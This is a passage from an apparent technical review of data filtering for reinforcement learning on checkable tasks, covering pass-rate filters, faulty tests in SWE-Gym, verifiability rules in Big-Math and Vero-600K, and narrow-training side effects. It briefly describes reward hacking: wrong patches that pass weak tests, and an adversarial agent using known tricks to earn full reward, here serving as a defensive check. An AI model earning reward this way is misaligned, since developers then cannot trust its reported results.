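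The extra attempts slow training. In *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a training step took 212 seconds with DAPO and 122 with GRPO. DAPO scored higher with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, averaging 39.8 on five maths benchmarks against 37.9, but it also differs from GRPO in other ways. Zhao and colleagues then replaced dynamic sampling with a small model that predicts each problem's pass rate and skips problems whose rate is likely to be very high or very low, before the main model attempts them. This version scored 40.3 and used 530 GPU-hours instead of 905.

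A fixed filter has a more lasting effect than dynamic sampling. With groups of 16 attempts, a problem with a true pass rate of 0.01 has a 15% chance of producing a mixed group each time it comes up under dynamic sampling. Over ten visits, the chance of at least one mixed group is about 80%, even if the model never improves. A fixed filter based on 16 attempts has an 85% chance of permanently removing the problem before training starts. Zhao and colleagues point out that estimates made in advance become outdated as the model improves.

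Bae and colleagues' online filter falls between these two approaches. It measures the pass rate again each time a problem comes up, so no exclusion is permanent. But a range such as 0.3 to 0.7 also drops groups that would have produced an update, so it changes the direction of updates as well as their size.

### The middle or the hardest tenth

Bae and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with 16 attempts per problem and averaged its scores on five maths benchmarks. Plain GRPO scored 26.3. Dropping only the groups whose attempts all succeeded or all failed raised the score to 27.3, and keeping only problems with pass rates from 0.3 to 0.7 raised it to 30.1. The 7B version scored 39.6, 39.9 and 41.8 respectively. Most of the gain came from also dropping some groups with mixed results, even though they carried some signal. Both filters exclude never-solved problems, where wrong reference answers collect,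 so the difference between them comes mainly from which sometimes-solved problems they keep.

These scores are noisy, though. Dropping only the never-solved groups gave the 3B model a score of 24.9, and dropping only the always-solved groups gave 24.2. Both scores are below plain GRPO's, even though the dropped groups should have contributed almost nothing to training, so differences of one or two points may be chance.

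Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025), in *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, made a different recommendation. They had a model attempt each GSM8K training problem five times and ranked the problems by pass rate. They then used GRPO to train on different subsets, each containing a tenth of the problems, for the same number of steps. The table shows the gain in test accuracy in percentage points.

| Model | Easiest tenth | Tenth near the median | Hardest tenth | Random tenth |
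|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3.5 | 26.7 | 34.2 | 29.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 8.3 | 24.3 | 39.4 | 34.9 |
| Phi-4 | 14.9 | 28.5 | 37.3 | 36.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.5 | 39.4 | 40.3 | 39.4 |

The hardest tenth was best for all four models, although it beat a random tenth by only about one point for Phi-4 and Llama-3.1-8B. The hardest tenth also came first for all three models that Pikus and colleagues tried on a task about tracking shuffled objects, which had 250 problems split evenly between training and testing.

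This conflicts with Bae and colleagues less than it seems to, because the two studies define middle difficulty differently. Pikus and colleagues use the median of the pool, which can be far from a pass rate of 0.5. In their pool, the hardest problems were the ones the models most often solved only sometimes during training. For the Qwen3 models and Phi-4 on GSM8K, the hardest tenth produced mixed results in 30% to 40% of steps, compared with 19% to 25% for the tenth near the median and 4% to 8% for the easiest tenth.

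A set of problems filtered once before training can become outdated, because pass rates change as the model improves. A problem that starts at a pass rate of 0.1 later moves through the middle range, while one that starts at 0.5 may soon stop producing groups with both right and wrong answers. Bae and colleagues avoid this by measuring a problem's pass rate again each time it comes up in training. When they instead filtered in advance, keeping problems with pass rates of 0.2 to 0.8 for the 3B model itself, the average score was 26.3, the same as without a filter. Filtering in advance with pass rates from the stronger Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave 28.4, and applying the range online gave 29.8.

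The stronger grading model's advantage fits Mistral's reasoning, since a stronger grader keeps harder problems that the trained model can learn to solve as it improves. But it conflicts with *Dynamic Sampling that Adapts*, where only measurements on the trained model helped consistently. A grader somewhat stronger than the trained model may be useful when the problem set is fixed, but two results this noisy aren't enough to confirm it.

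The "hard" problems in the study by Pikus and colleagues may not all have been mathematically hard. Qwen3-14B gained 39 points, so it started below 61% on grade-school problems, while the older and smaller Mistral-7B scored above 80% after fine-tuning in *DART-Math*. Many of Qwen3-14B's early failures may have come from unfinished or badly formatted answers. If so, choosing the hardest tenth partly meant choosing problems that taught the model to answer in the required form.

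Whether choosing the hardest tenth works also depends on the pool. It works if the model can eventually solve those problems, which is likely for GSM8K. In a pool like Magistral's, which still had many problems that the 24B model couldn't solve, the hardest tenth might produce few mixed groups.

A higher share of mixed groups isn't always better, either. Mistral tried rewarding code by the fraction of tests it passed instead of all or nothing. This cut the amount of discarded data to about a third, but the model scored 2% lower on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. Mistral suggests that partial rewards may have encouraged incorrect solutions.

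### What goes missing with the easy problems

W. James Popham, an American specialist in educational testing, criticised a similar practice in standardised school tests. Test makers want questions that spread students' scores apart. The variance of a question's score is again p(1 − p), where p is now the share of students who answer correctly. Questions that nearly everyone gets right add little spread, so test makers tend to drop them. Popham objected that these questions often cover the material that teachers consider most important and have taught best, so the test leaves out much of what schools do well.

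A pass-rate filter also removes problems that test skills the model has already mastered. With GRPO, this does no harm while the model keeps those skills. But if training on other problems damages a skill, the model would fail some of the removed problems, and the resulting mixed groups would produce updates that help restore it. A fixed filter removes this safeguard, which dynamic sampling keeps. In supervised fine-tuning, the filter reduces the training signal immediately, because the model would have trained on every easy example that the filter drops.

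Magistral shows little sign of such damage. After reinforcement learning, its score rose from 91.0% to 94.3% on a sample of the MATH test, from 86.8 to 87.4 on instruction following, and from 87.2 to 87.4 on Mistral's internal test of function calling. These tests are broad, so they could miss the loss of a narrow skill. The small GSM8K losses under Prop2Diff suggest that the risk is greater in fine-tuning. Mistral found that reinforcement learning benefited from a small set of very clean, difficult problems, but that variety was important in the data used to fine-tune Magistral Small, a smaller model.

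## Mislabelled coding tasks that survive a pass-rate filter in SWE-Gym

Dropping never-solved maths problems also removes many wrong reference answers, but this works less well for programming tasks. Tests check these tasks, and they can reject some correct programs while accepting others, so a mislabelled task may still have a pass rate that the filter keeps. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, measured how often this happens in SWE-Gym, a public collection of 2,438 programming tasks, and how it affects training. SWE-Gym isn't strictly synthetic, because its tasks come from real software projects, but developers filter such collections by pass rate in the same way.

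### How hidden tests become reward labels

Each task starts from an issue (a written report of a bug or missing feature) on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Someone on the project fixed the issue and submitted tests along with the fix. Some of the tests fail on the old code, and the rest check that existing features still work. In training, a model gets the issue and the code from before the fix, but not the tests, and writes a patch (a set of changes to the code). The reward is 1 if the patch passes all the tests and 0 otherwise.

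Collections like SWE-Gym admit a task if the reference fix passes the tests and the old code fails them. This shows that a model can earn the reward, but other correct fixes might fail and wrong ones might pass. *Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the person who writes such tests already has the fix, so they usually write the tests to protect that fix rather than to define what any correct solution must do.

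Zhang and colleagues found both false negatives and false positives. One test fails correct patches because it relies on a private method and a private flag that the issue never mentions. In another task, from the data analysis library pandas, a patch passed every test although it ignored one of the function's options.

### Why an error needed a failed test run

Zhang and colleagues first removed duplicates and unusable tasks, which left 2,265, and screened out some more with defective descriptions. They then looked for false negatives as follows:

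1. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, models from Anthropic and OpenAI, each judged every assertion in the tests that the old code fails. An assertion is a single check within a test, for example that an error message has a certain wording. The models saw the issue, the reference fix and the related code, but not the task's pass rate. Either model could flag an assertion that might reject a correct fix.
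2. For each flagged assertion, each model wrote a "witness", a patch that follows the issue but differs from the reference fix in the flagged detail. It then ran the tests on the witness.
3. On 374 tasks, mostly ones where the two models disagreed or were unsure, each model reviewed the other's witness and they debated the case. This cleared 171 tasks.
4. A task counted as mislabelled only if the tests rejected a witness that its author considered a reasonable reading of the issue.

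Running the tests guards against a model misreading them and reporting a problem that doesn't exist. It can't show whether the witness is a reasonable fix, which the models still have to judge.

The models judged the assertions of 2,001 tasks and found that 1,091 (55%) had a test that rejects correct fixes. Both models upheld 963 of these verdicts, and in 810 cases their separate witnesses failed the same test. About half of the 1,091 tasks had tests for behaviour that was not requested in the issue. Unspecified interfaces, exact strings and arbitrary design choices were each a factor in about a fifth of the tasks.

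Two of the researchers checked a sample without knowing the verdicts. They agreed that 33 of 45 flagged assertions depended on something that neither the issue nor the code settled. These included all eight from never-solved tasks, but only 25 of the 37 from sometimes-solved tasks. The verdicts therefore seem less reliable for the tasks that a pass-rate filter keeps.

Repairing the issues gave a more direct check. Where possible, Claude added the missing requirement to the issue without revealing the solution. One issue required an error when removing a permission that doesn't exist, but the test also required an exact error message. Qwen3.5-9B, the model that Zhang and colleagues later trained, failed the original task in all eight attempts. After Claude added a sentence giving the message, it succeeded in seven of eight. Across 154 repaired tasks, the number of successes in eight attempts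 rose by 2.1 on average, while 92 tasks with unchanged issues showed no change.

Only 184 of 588 attempted repairs passed every check, and Zhang and colleagues removed the other flawed tasks. The remaining 1,087 tasks make up SWE-Gym-Verified, including 138 that Qwen3.5-9B never solved.

### Most never-solved tasks have a faulty test

Zhang and colleagues drew their original training set of 512 tasks from SWE-Gym. Qwen3.5-9B never solved 77 of them in eight attempts and sometimes solved the other 435. A test rejected correct fixes in 74% of the never-solved tasks and 20% of the sometimes-solved ones. These shares fall to 68% and 13% when counting only the verdicts that both models upheld. Human annotators had labelled many of the same tasks for an earlier study, and based on their labels, the shares are 61% and 21% in the larger pool from which the set was drawn.

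The link between unsolved tasks and faulty tests grew stronger with more attempts. Zhang and colleagues gave the never-solved tasks in the pool 16 more attempts with a larger budget. Of the tasks that remained unsolved, 79% had a faulty test, compared with 34% of those the model now solved.

A pass rate of zero is a good reason to suspect a task's tests, but dropping never-solved tasks would remove only 57 of the 142 flawed tasks in this set, or 40%. The other 85 are in the sometimes-solved group, which has a lower share of flawed tasks (20%, against 74% of never-solved tasks) but is much larger.

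That 40% depends heavily on how Zhang and colleagues built the set. They limited never-solved tasks to 15% of it, although these made up 54% of the pool. At error rates of 71% for never-solved tasks and 18% for the rest, dropping the never-solved tasks would remove about 82% of the pool's flawed tasks. Nearly a fifth of the remaining tasks would still have a test that rejects correct fixes.

### The errors that reach the model

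Zhang and colleagues traced the flawed tasks through three GRPO runs on the original set. The runs contained 3,840 groups of eight attempts, and 2,365 of these carried gradient. Never-solved flawed tasks produced 21 of the gradient-carrying groups, while sometimes-solved flawed tasks produced 461. Dropping never-solved tasks would therefore remove only about 4% of the gradient-carrying groups that come from flawed tasks. The remaining 461 make up 19.5% of all gradient-carrying groups, or 12.2% counting only verdicts that both models upheld.

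A test that rejects every reasonable patch produces no gradient, but one that rejects only some of them produces the mixed results that a pass-rate filter selects. The argument for using problems of medium difficulty is that each group of attempts carries more signal, which assumes that the signal is correct.

A pass-rate filter can keep a task whose hidden test requires something the issue doesn't specify. One pandas issue proposes phasing out the option to pass JSON, a common data format, to a function as literal text, but doesn't give the wording of the warning that users should see. The hidden test requires the project's own wording, which ends "To read from a literal string, wrap it in a 'StringIO' object." Qwen3.5-9B passed in two of eight attempts before training, so even the narrow range used for INTELLECT-2, one to four successes in eight, would keep this task.

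In one group during training, all eight attempts added a warning. Two reproduced the project's sentence and passed, four failed only the wording test, and two failed at least one other test. The average reward was 0.25. Zhang and colleagues used a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so each passing attempt had an advantage of 0.75 and each of the other six had −0.25. The update discouraged the four attempts with different wording as strongly as the two with other failures.

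If a fairer test had also accepted those four, the average reward would have been 0.75, giving each of the six passing attempts an advantage of 0.25 and each of the other two −0.75. The update would then have reinforced fixing the issue, rather than producing a sentence that the model could only guess or remember from earlier training. Over the task's six visits in two of the runs, 15 attempts failed only this test, and 11 of them passed once the researchers removed the check on the wording.

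Other tasks show the same pattern. Zhang and colleagues were able to disable every flagged assertion in 20 flawed tasks that were sometimes solved, and then reran the tests. About 30% of the attempts that had failed now passed, and 26 of the 49 groups that carried a gradient contained at least one of these newly passing attempts.

A never-solved task can also mislead the model on the rare occasions when it produces a gradient. In one such task, the issue calls for splitting one function's results into pages, but a test also requires this for a second function. Of 40 attempts during training, 30 failed only the test of the second function. Only one attempt changed both functions, and it was the only one to earn a reward.

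### Original, filtered and audited sets

Zhang and colleagues compared the original set with three others, each also containing 512 tasks:

- **Filtered.** This set replaces the 77 never-solved tasks with sometimes-solved ones from the same pool. It still has 97 tasks with a test that rejects correct fixes.
- **Audited.** These tasks come from SWE-Gym-Verified, with the same number of never-solved tasks as the original set and nearly the same average pass rate. The two sets share 314 tasks.
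- **Audited with extra tests.** This set has the same tasks as the audited one, plus new tests meant to catch false positives.

They trained Qwen3.5-9B on each set three times with different random seeds, and used 100 separate tasks to choose the best checkpoint from each run. The table shows the percentage of attempts that solved held-out tasks, as means and standard deviations over the three runs. The held-out tasks come from SWE-bench Verified (397 tasks) and the second version of SWE-bench Pro (638 tasks), neither of which shares a software project with the training data.

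| Training set | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | Average gain over the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 57.2 | 53.8 | |
| Original | 60.2 ± 2.1 | 53.5 ± 2.1 | 1.4 ± 0.9 |
| Filtered | 61.3 ± 2.1 | 51.4 ± 3.0 | 0.9 ± 2.5 |
| Audited | 62.6 ± 1.1 | 56.2 ± 1.3 | 3.9 ± 1.2 |
| Audited with extra tests | 62.6 ± 1.0 | 57.3 ± 3.7 | 4.5 ± 2.2 |

The audited set beat the original by 2.4 points on Verified and 2.7 on Pro. Individual runs overlap on each benchmark, so neither difference is convincing alone. Averaged over both benchmarks, the audited runs gained 5.1, 2.8 and 4.0 points and the original runs gained 0.4, 2.3 and 1.5, so every audited run beat every original run. If the two sets were equally good, this would happen one time in 20, so the evidence for a difference is fairly strong but not conclusive.

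The comparison between the filtered and original sets is less certain because one filtered run scored 5.7 points below the base model on Pro. Without that run, the filtered set's average gain would be 2.3 points, more than the original set's but still less than the audited set's.

These results are evidence for a correctness effect because the audited and original sets match in size and difficulty, so a different mix of easy and hard tasks can't easily explain the gap. The amount of signal doesn't explain it either, because the filtered set had the highest share of gradient-carrying groups (70.8%, against 65.9% for the audited set and 61.6% for the original). But about a fifth of those groups in each of the filtered and original sets came from tasks whose tests reject correct fixes.

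The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of correct labels, because the two sets also contain different tasks. Only 42 tasks in the audited set have repaired issues, and most of the difference between the sets comes from removing flawed tasks and adding others. The never-solved tasks in the audited set also gave the model more to learn from, producing 6.9% of the set's gradient-carrying groups, compared with 2.6% in the original set. Some of the gain may therefore come from practice on hard tasks that the model could eventually solve, and Zhang and colleagues couldn't separate this from the benefit of fewer wrong rewards.

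The gap also took time to appear. On the 100 tasks used to choose checkpoints, the original set's average peaked at 52.5% after 30 training steps and fell to 48.0% by step 80, while the audited set finished at 53.0%. The model may first learn general skills from either set and later adapt to the faulty tests, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test that explanation.

The experiment covers one nine-billion-parameter model, one collection of tasks and one training method. The original set was cleaner than the data many developers start with, because Zhang and colleagues had already removed vague issues and cut the share of never-solved tasks from 54% to 15%. Auditing and pass-rate filtering might both help more on less filtered data, where over half of the tasks would initially produce almost no gradient.

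Liu and colleagues tested something similar with a smaller model and 3,606 tasks from another collection, R2E-Gym. To save compute, they dropped a task during training once the model had failed all eight attempts at it on three consecutive visits. Average accuracy on SWE-bench Verified was 53.2% with this rule and 53.9% without it. The difference is within the noise, as we would expect if the dropped tasks rarely produce a gradient.

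### Faulty tests in the benchmarks

The benchmarks have label errors too. OpenAI audited the 27.6% of SWE-bench Verified tasks that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of the audited tasks had tests that rejected working solutions (*Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, 2026). OpenAI later reviewed SWE-bench Pro, found about 30% of its tasks flawed and withdrew its endorsement, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* (2026). Zhang and colleagues used a revised version of Pro, which may still contain errors.

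They assume that these errors affect all the training sets equally. This assumption may be wrong, because the benchmarks and SWE-Gym both take tests from GitHub projects in the same way. A model that learns to guess a project's preferred wording might score higher on a benchmark whose tests require such wording. If so, the scores would understate the benefit of the audited set.

### Wrong patches that pass

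Zhang and colleagues also examined 1,854 different patches that passed the tests for the audited tasks. They counted a patch as a false positive only if both models judged it wrong and a script showed that it broke something that had worked before. By this strict rule, 26% were false positives, and another 37% were uncertain. The share of false positives among passing patches stayed between 19% and 36% whatever the pass rate, so the pass rate is little help in finding them.

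The extra tests in the fourth training set had little effect. Zhang and colleagues wrote 493 tests for 143 of the 512 tasks, and these caught about a quarter of the false positives in a sample. During training, the average reward on the 143 tasks was about 13 points lower than with the old tests. But applying the new tests to patches from the models trained without them lowered the reward by about as much. In the two pairs of runs where Zhang and colleagues could measure it, training with the new tests raised the rate of passing them by only 0.4 and 1.8 points. Held-out scores changed by only −0.1 points on Verified and 1.1 on Pro. The benchmarks' own tests accept wrong patches, so these scores can't show whether the model wrote fewer of them.

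Liu and colleagues got a different result from a larger intervention. They had an agent write plausible but wrong patches for 17,861 tasks from three public collections and run each task's tests on them. In 5,351 tasks, at least one wrong patch earned the full reward. One issue was an error when inverting black-and-white images. Its test ran the function without checking the result, so a patch that returned the image unchanged passed.

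They strengthened the tests for 4,909 of these tasks, then trained Qwen3.5-4B on 4,889 of them, once with the old tests and once with the new. The model trained with the new tests scored 59.1% on SWE-bench Verified after 200 steps, while the one trained with the old tests never scored above 55.5% in its first 350.

Since the tasks were identical, this comparison isolates the effect of correctness better than the one between the audited and original sets. But each result comes from one run, and the tests also affected which tasks the model kept practising on. Liu and colleagues retired a task once all eight of the model's attempts passed. After 250 steps, they had retired 40.9% of the tasks under the old tests and 29.0% under the new ones. Some tasks were probably retired under the old tests because wrong patches passed.

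The two studies may not conflict. Every task in the experiment by Liu and colleagues had tests known to accept a wrong patch, while the extra tests from Zhang and colleagues covered only 28% of their set. The studies also differed in model size and training method.

### Screening whole tasks

Other developers judge each task as a whole, without tracing its errors to single assertions. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Team used an agent to judge whether each task's instructions were clear and whether its tests matched them. In the best configuration for judging that match, 76% of the tasks the agent approved were acceptable to human annotators, and it approved 87% of the acceptable ones. The team found many more low-quality tasks among those that a model never solved. Training on the filtered data improved scores on SWE-bench Pro and a multilingual benchmark, with little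 change on SWE-bench Verified. The filter also removes many never-solved tasks, so the gains could come partly from the change in difficulty.

To test for both kinds of error, Liu and colleagues had their agent write correct patches that differed from the reference fix, as well as the plausible wrong patches. Tests rejected correct patches in 17.6% of the 17,861 tasks. Including the tasks whose issues the agent rewrote to add a missing requirement raises the share to about a quarter, still far below the 55% in SWE-Gym. The collections differ, and Zhang and colleagues counted a task as flawed if it had even one bad assertion.

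Training on the 7,500 tasks that Liu and colleagues kept gave better scores at all five points they compared than training on 7,500 others from the same sources. However, the agent had rejected over 90% of the comparison tasks, although it had accepted 42% of the full pool. The difference in scores therefore probably overstates what a developer would gain by filtering an ordinary pool.

Reflection AI combined several of these checks for Beam. For its software engineering tasks, one agent looked for tests that reject reasonable solutions, and another tried to pass the tests with incomplete or incorrect solutions. Reflection AI discarded tasks that failed either check and tasks that a reference model solved reliably. From a separate set of command-line tasks, it discarded those that a strong model failed on every one of a fixed number of attempts. It also discarded those in which an adversarial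 agent, given a list of known tricks, earned the full reward without a proper solution.

The first of these command-line rules probably removes many broken tasks, but it also removes sound ones that are hard. Reflection AI acknowledges that repeated failure doesn't prove a task is impossible. During training, Qwen3.5-9B earned a reward in 7.6% of its attempts at tasks in the audited SWE-Gym set that it had never solved before training, compared with 0.8% for the flawed never-solved tasks in the original set. The adversarial check finds errors that a pass rate would miss, but it discards tasks that better tests might save. Liu and colleagues produced stronger tests for 92% of the tasks whose tests had accepted a wrong patch.

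## Keeping only questions with a checkable answer in Big-Math and Vero-600K

Developers usually apply a verifiability filter before they measure pass rates, as Mistral did for Magistral. The documentation for Big-Math, a maths dataset, and Vero-600K, a dataset of questions about images, is detailed enough to show what such filters remove.

### One topic posed three ways

The earlier problem about whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 divisible by neither 6 nor 10 has one numerical answer, so a program can compare the reply with 767. A dataset could also include a request to prove that the textbook method (subtract the multiples of 6 and of 10, then add back the multiples of 30) works for any upper limit. The result is already in the question, so there is no final answer to compare, and a sound proof can take many forms. A third kind of question could be whether a beginner should learn the textbook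 method or counting in blocks of thirty, on which two good replies might disagree.

A simple answer matcher gives the calculation a survival weight of 1 and gives the proof and the request for judgement a weight of 0. All three involve the same mathematics, but only the proof requires the model to justify every step, and only the request for judgement requires it to think about a reader. A reply to the calculation earns the same reward with or without an explanation.

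### What Big-Math removes

Albalak, Phung and colleagues (2025), in *Big-Math*, gathered 643,374 problems from public collections for use in reinforcement learning. They wanted problems with a single checkable answer, in the form of a number or formula, and no list of options to guess from. They call this last property "open-ended", a term that more often describes essays and advice. The main steps were these:

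1. They cleaned each source separately, removing near-duplicates, problems that relied on drawings, and problems whose solutions didn't mark exactly one final answer. This left 463,426.
2. They searched for unsuitable formats with text patterns and a language model. The search flagged 117,018 multiple-choice questions, 87,984 questions with several parts, 40,509 proofs, 5,375 yes/no questions and 949 true/false questions, with some overlap.
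3. They removed further duplicates, problems in other languages and problems containing web links.
4. For most sources, they had two Llama models attempt the problems, the smaller one 64 times each, and removed any problem that neither model ever solved.
5. They rewrote some of the multiple-choice questions without the options and added 47,010 of these to the 204,112 problems that had survived.

The fourth step is a pass-rate filter, and Albalak and colleagues acknowledge that it very likely removes the hardest sound problems.

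The format rules affect some sources much more than others. About three quarters of the flagged proofs came from a collection of olympiad problems, and only five came from Orca-Math, a set of grade-school problems written by a language model. The table shows each source's percentage of the dataset at three points.

| Source | Original pool | After filtering | With rewritten questions |
|---|---|---|---|
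| Orca-Math | 24 | 41 | 33 |
| Chinese school exams | 43 | 31 | 39 |
| Olympiad problems | 23 | 16 | 17 |
| Other sources | 10 | 12 | 11 |

Filtering moved the mix toward grade-school word problems. Rewriting undid about half of that shift but brought back few of the olympiad problems. Some of the change came from removing duplicates and unsolved problems rather than from filtering by format. A language model had written or rewritten 52% of the final dataset, compared with about 24% of the original pool.

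The mix of subjects in the final dataset is also uneven. By one classification, a third of the problems are word problems and only about 130 are in abstract algebra. But a second classification puts roughly 10,000 problems under university topics such as differential equations and field theory, so the subject labels are rough. Albalak and colleagues don't give the subjects of the original pool, so the shares by source are better evidence of what the filters did.

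### Questions that a model can guess

Albalak and colleagues removed multiple-choice questions, although these are the easiest to check, because a lucky guess earns the full reward, which reinforces whatever reasoning came before the guess.

A pass-rate filter can't detect guessing on multiple-choice questions. If a model guesses at random among four options, the chance that one to four of its eight attempts succeed is 87%, so the range used for INTELLECT-2 would keep most such questions. With two options, random guessing gives an average pass rate of 0.5, which looks like the ideal difficulty.

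Moonshot AI also excluded multiple-choice, true/false and proof questions from the reinforcement learning data for its model Kimi k1.5. For general questions, it had a model guess the answer without writing any reasoning, and removed the question if any of eight guesses was right. Unlike a rule about question format, this test catches guessable questions of any form, including those where the answer is usually 0 or 1. It also removes questions that the model can answer from memory, so it favours problems that take several steps.

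Rewriting a multiple-choice question without its options keeps the topic in the dataset, but it works only if the answer is still hard to guess. "What is the sum of the prime factors of 2010?" works without options. Albalak and colleagues give a failed example that asks which of two products is larger, which is still effectively multiple choice because the only possible answers are "greater", "less" and "equal". Of the rewritten questions, 88,983 passed their checks. They then kept those that at least one of two models solved, unless the smaller model always solved them, which left 48,698. The final 47,010 are about 40% of the multiple-choice questions they had flagged.

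### Ambiguity, single answers and precision in Vero-600K

Vero-600K covers a wider range of tasks, with 100,000 examples in each of six categories, including charts, science and spatial reasoning. Sarch, Cai and colleagues (*Vero*, 2026) built it to train vision-language models, which take both images and text as input. Some of its 59 source datasets are themselves synthetic.

Sarch and colleagues started with more than 250 datasets and dropped those with few examples, low-resolution images or questions with only two possible answers. They then inspected about 50 examples from each of the remaining 100 or so datasets, checking for correct labels, a single verifiable answer and a format their reward functions could handle.

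Next, a large vision-language model screened individual questions. It rejected a question if the image didn't show what it referred to, the wording was vague, the question wasn't in English, the visible content didn't support a single objectively correct answer, or the answer needed more numerical precision than the image supported. For example, a question that asked for two decimal places from a chart with gridlines every ten units would be rejected for requiring too much precision.

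A final filter standardised the reference answers and removed any that contained several values, a formula that doesn't reduce to a number, or a description that a program would have to match by meaning. Sarch and colleagues exempted captioning and instruction following from these removals because answers to those tasks are free text. They also skipped this filter for spatial tasks and for locating objects in images, where the answers already had a standard form.

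Screening the questions raised scores on spatial tasks by 1.9 points and lowered them on science and mathematics by 1.8 points, and the average over five categories barely changed. Standardising the answers raised general knowledge scores by 2.1 points and made little difference elsewhere. These comparisons have no error bars, but they give little sign that stricter rules on ambiguity improve a model overall.

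### Tasks that end in a readable state

For agents that operate a computer, the final state of the machine serves as the checkable answer. Tencent's Hy Frontier Team trains such an agent with reinforcement learning in *UI-Mate* (2026). After the agent stops, a program inspects the files, application settings or databases and returns 1 or 0. The program must return 0 for the starting state and 1 for a reference state in which the task is complete. The team rejects tasks whose set-up doesn't expose the information the program needs.

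A request to rename every file in a folder by date would pass these rules, but a request to tidy the folder so that a new colleague could find things would pass only if someone turned "tidy" into a list of conditions. *UI-Mate* also repairs some ambiguous instructions, which keeps the task but means the agent no longer has to work out what the user meant.

To test a checker, the team constructs a plausible but wrong final state, which the checker should reject, and a different correct one, which it should accept. Liu and colleagues similarly tested programming tasks with right and wrong patches. These tests make the rewards more accurate but don't bring back tasks that have no readable result.

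### Subject, format and what counts as finishing

Verifiability rules can skew the mix of subjects in a dataset. In Big-Math, for example, they remove olympiad problems and raise the share of school arithmetic. Even if every subject remains, the rules can skew answers toward numbers, letters and short phrases. They also narrow what counts as finishing a task. A correct value or final state earns the reward, but a clear explanation, a useful question to the user or a warning that the task has no answer usually earns nothing.

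Correcting one of these skews may leave the others in place. For example, Reflection AI rewrites derivations as short-answer questions, which corrects only the skew in subject.

### Whether the skew reaches behaviour

Sarch and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, with and without the captioning and instruction-following category. The table shows the model's average score on three benchmarks of open-ended answers and instruction following.

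| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 64.8 |
| Five other categories, answers in tags | 26.8 |
| Five other categories, with added formatting instructions | 47.7 |
| All six categories, marked by a maths checker | 34.3 |
| All six categories, each with a suitable verifier | 70.6 |

Without open-ended examples, the model began to give terse answers to everything. Sarch and colleagues recovered 21 of the 38 lost points by changing the instructions and the answer format, so much of the loss came from a habit that prompting could override. They recovered the other 17 only when they added open-ended examples and a language model to judge the replies.

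Including open-ended examples isn't enough if a maths checker grades them. The run that used this checker had the same 600,000 examples as the best run but scored 36 points lower. Grading open-ended replies this way produces a correctness effect, because the checker rejects most good ones, whereas leaving out the category produces a selection effect.

The score with the maths checker was even lower than the 47.7 from leaving the category out, possibly because Sarch and colleagues also gave a small reward for correct formatting. When the checker rejects every reply in a group, their rewards can differ only because of formatting, and dividing by the standard deviation turns that small difference into a full-sized update.

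Sarch and colleagues also trained separate models on 100,000 examples from a single category each. Training on any category other than captioning and instruction following lowered the open-ended score of Qwen2.5-VL-7B by 16 to 36 points and that of the newer Qwen3-VL-8B by 7 to 14. A mixture of all six categories, with the same total number of examples, improved both models in every category, so dataset size doesn't explain the losses.

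Training Qwen2.5-VL-7B only on captioning and instruction following also lowered its scores in the five other categories, by 2 to 8 points. Narrow training in general therefore seems to cause the damage, although the damage was much larger when training left out these open-ended tasks.

The categories also affected how the models reasoned. Across a balanced set of tasks, the version of Qwen3-VL-8B trained on science and mathematics backtracked in 48% of its reasoning traces, compared with an average of 27%. The version trained to locate and count objects showed less awareness of its own uncertainty and limits.

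The 70.6 may be somewhat inflated. Qwen3-32B judged the open-ended replies during training and was also a judge in the evaluation, so the model may have learned that judge's preferences. This can't explain the fall to 26.8, since that run was trained without a judge.

### The data or the training method

Training only on checkable maths doesn't always damage other abilities. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) took more than 20 open-weight reasoning models with strong maths scores and tested them on other tasks, including scientific questions, coding, conversation and instruction following. The gains in maths carried over to other areas in only some of the models.

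Those models differ in their data, starting points and training methods, so the comparison can't show which of these mattered. The same study therefore trained Qwen3-14B on maths alone with different methods. Gains from reinforcement learning generally carried over well to other tasks, while supervised fine-tuning often made the model lose general abilities. Magistral fits this pattern, since its instruction-following score rose slightly after reinforcement learning on checkable problems.

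The losses in *Vero* show that reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee this result. Sarch and colleagues used smaller models that also process images, and removed the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. Their answer format also caused much of the loss. Any of these could explain the difference from the text-only study.

They also compared training methods on the full Vero-600K dataset. Supervised fine-tuning left the open-ended score almost unchanged at 64.1, while reinforcement learning raised it to 70.6. On charts, fine-tuning lowered the score from 57.6 to 52.5 and reinforcement learning raised it to 61.9. But the fine-tuned model learned to give answers without reasoning, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method either. The training method affects how far a narrow dataset changes a model, but these studies don't show that either method is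 safe in general.

### Rewriting open-ended tasks as multiple choice

Albalak and colleagues turned multiple-choice questions into questions without options. *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) instead turns open-ended prompts into multiple-choice questions. It uses about 20,000 prompts from datasets in which each prompt has a preferred and a rejected reply. The model sees the prompt and both replies in random order, reasons about them, and names the better one. Its answer is a single letter, so a program can check it even if the original prompt asked for a story.

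Training on these questions alone made the model's replies very short. The prompts were open-ended and only the required answer was narrow, so the skew was in format, not subject. But the reply lengths were measured on the training questions, where short replies are natural, so they don't show how much training shortened replies to ordinary requests.

To counter the collapse in length, Zhang and colleagues added a small amount of ordinary writing practice. A reward model, trained to score replies, graded this practice, which had a weight of 0.1 in the training objective. With the same number of examples and the same amount of computing, the combined method scored higher on average than training with the reward model alone, by 2.6 points for an eight-billion-parameter model and 3.29 points for a 14-billion-parameter one.

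These averages are hard to interpret. They give equal weight to the raw scores of seven benchmarks with very different scales, including one scored out of ten. Two of the seven test instruction following, and their scores are much higher than most of the others. A gain on those two could raise the average a lot without much improvement in writing.

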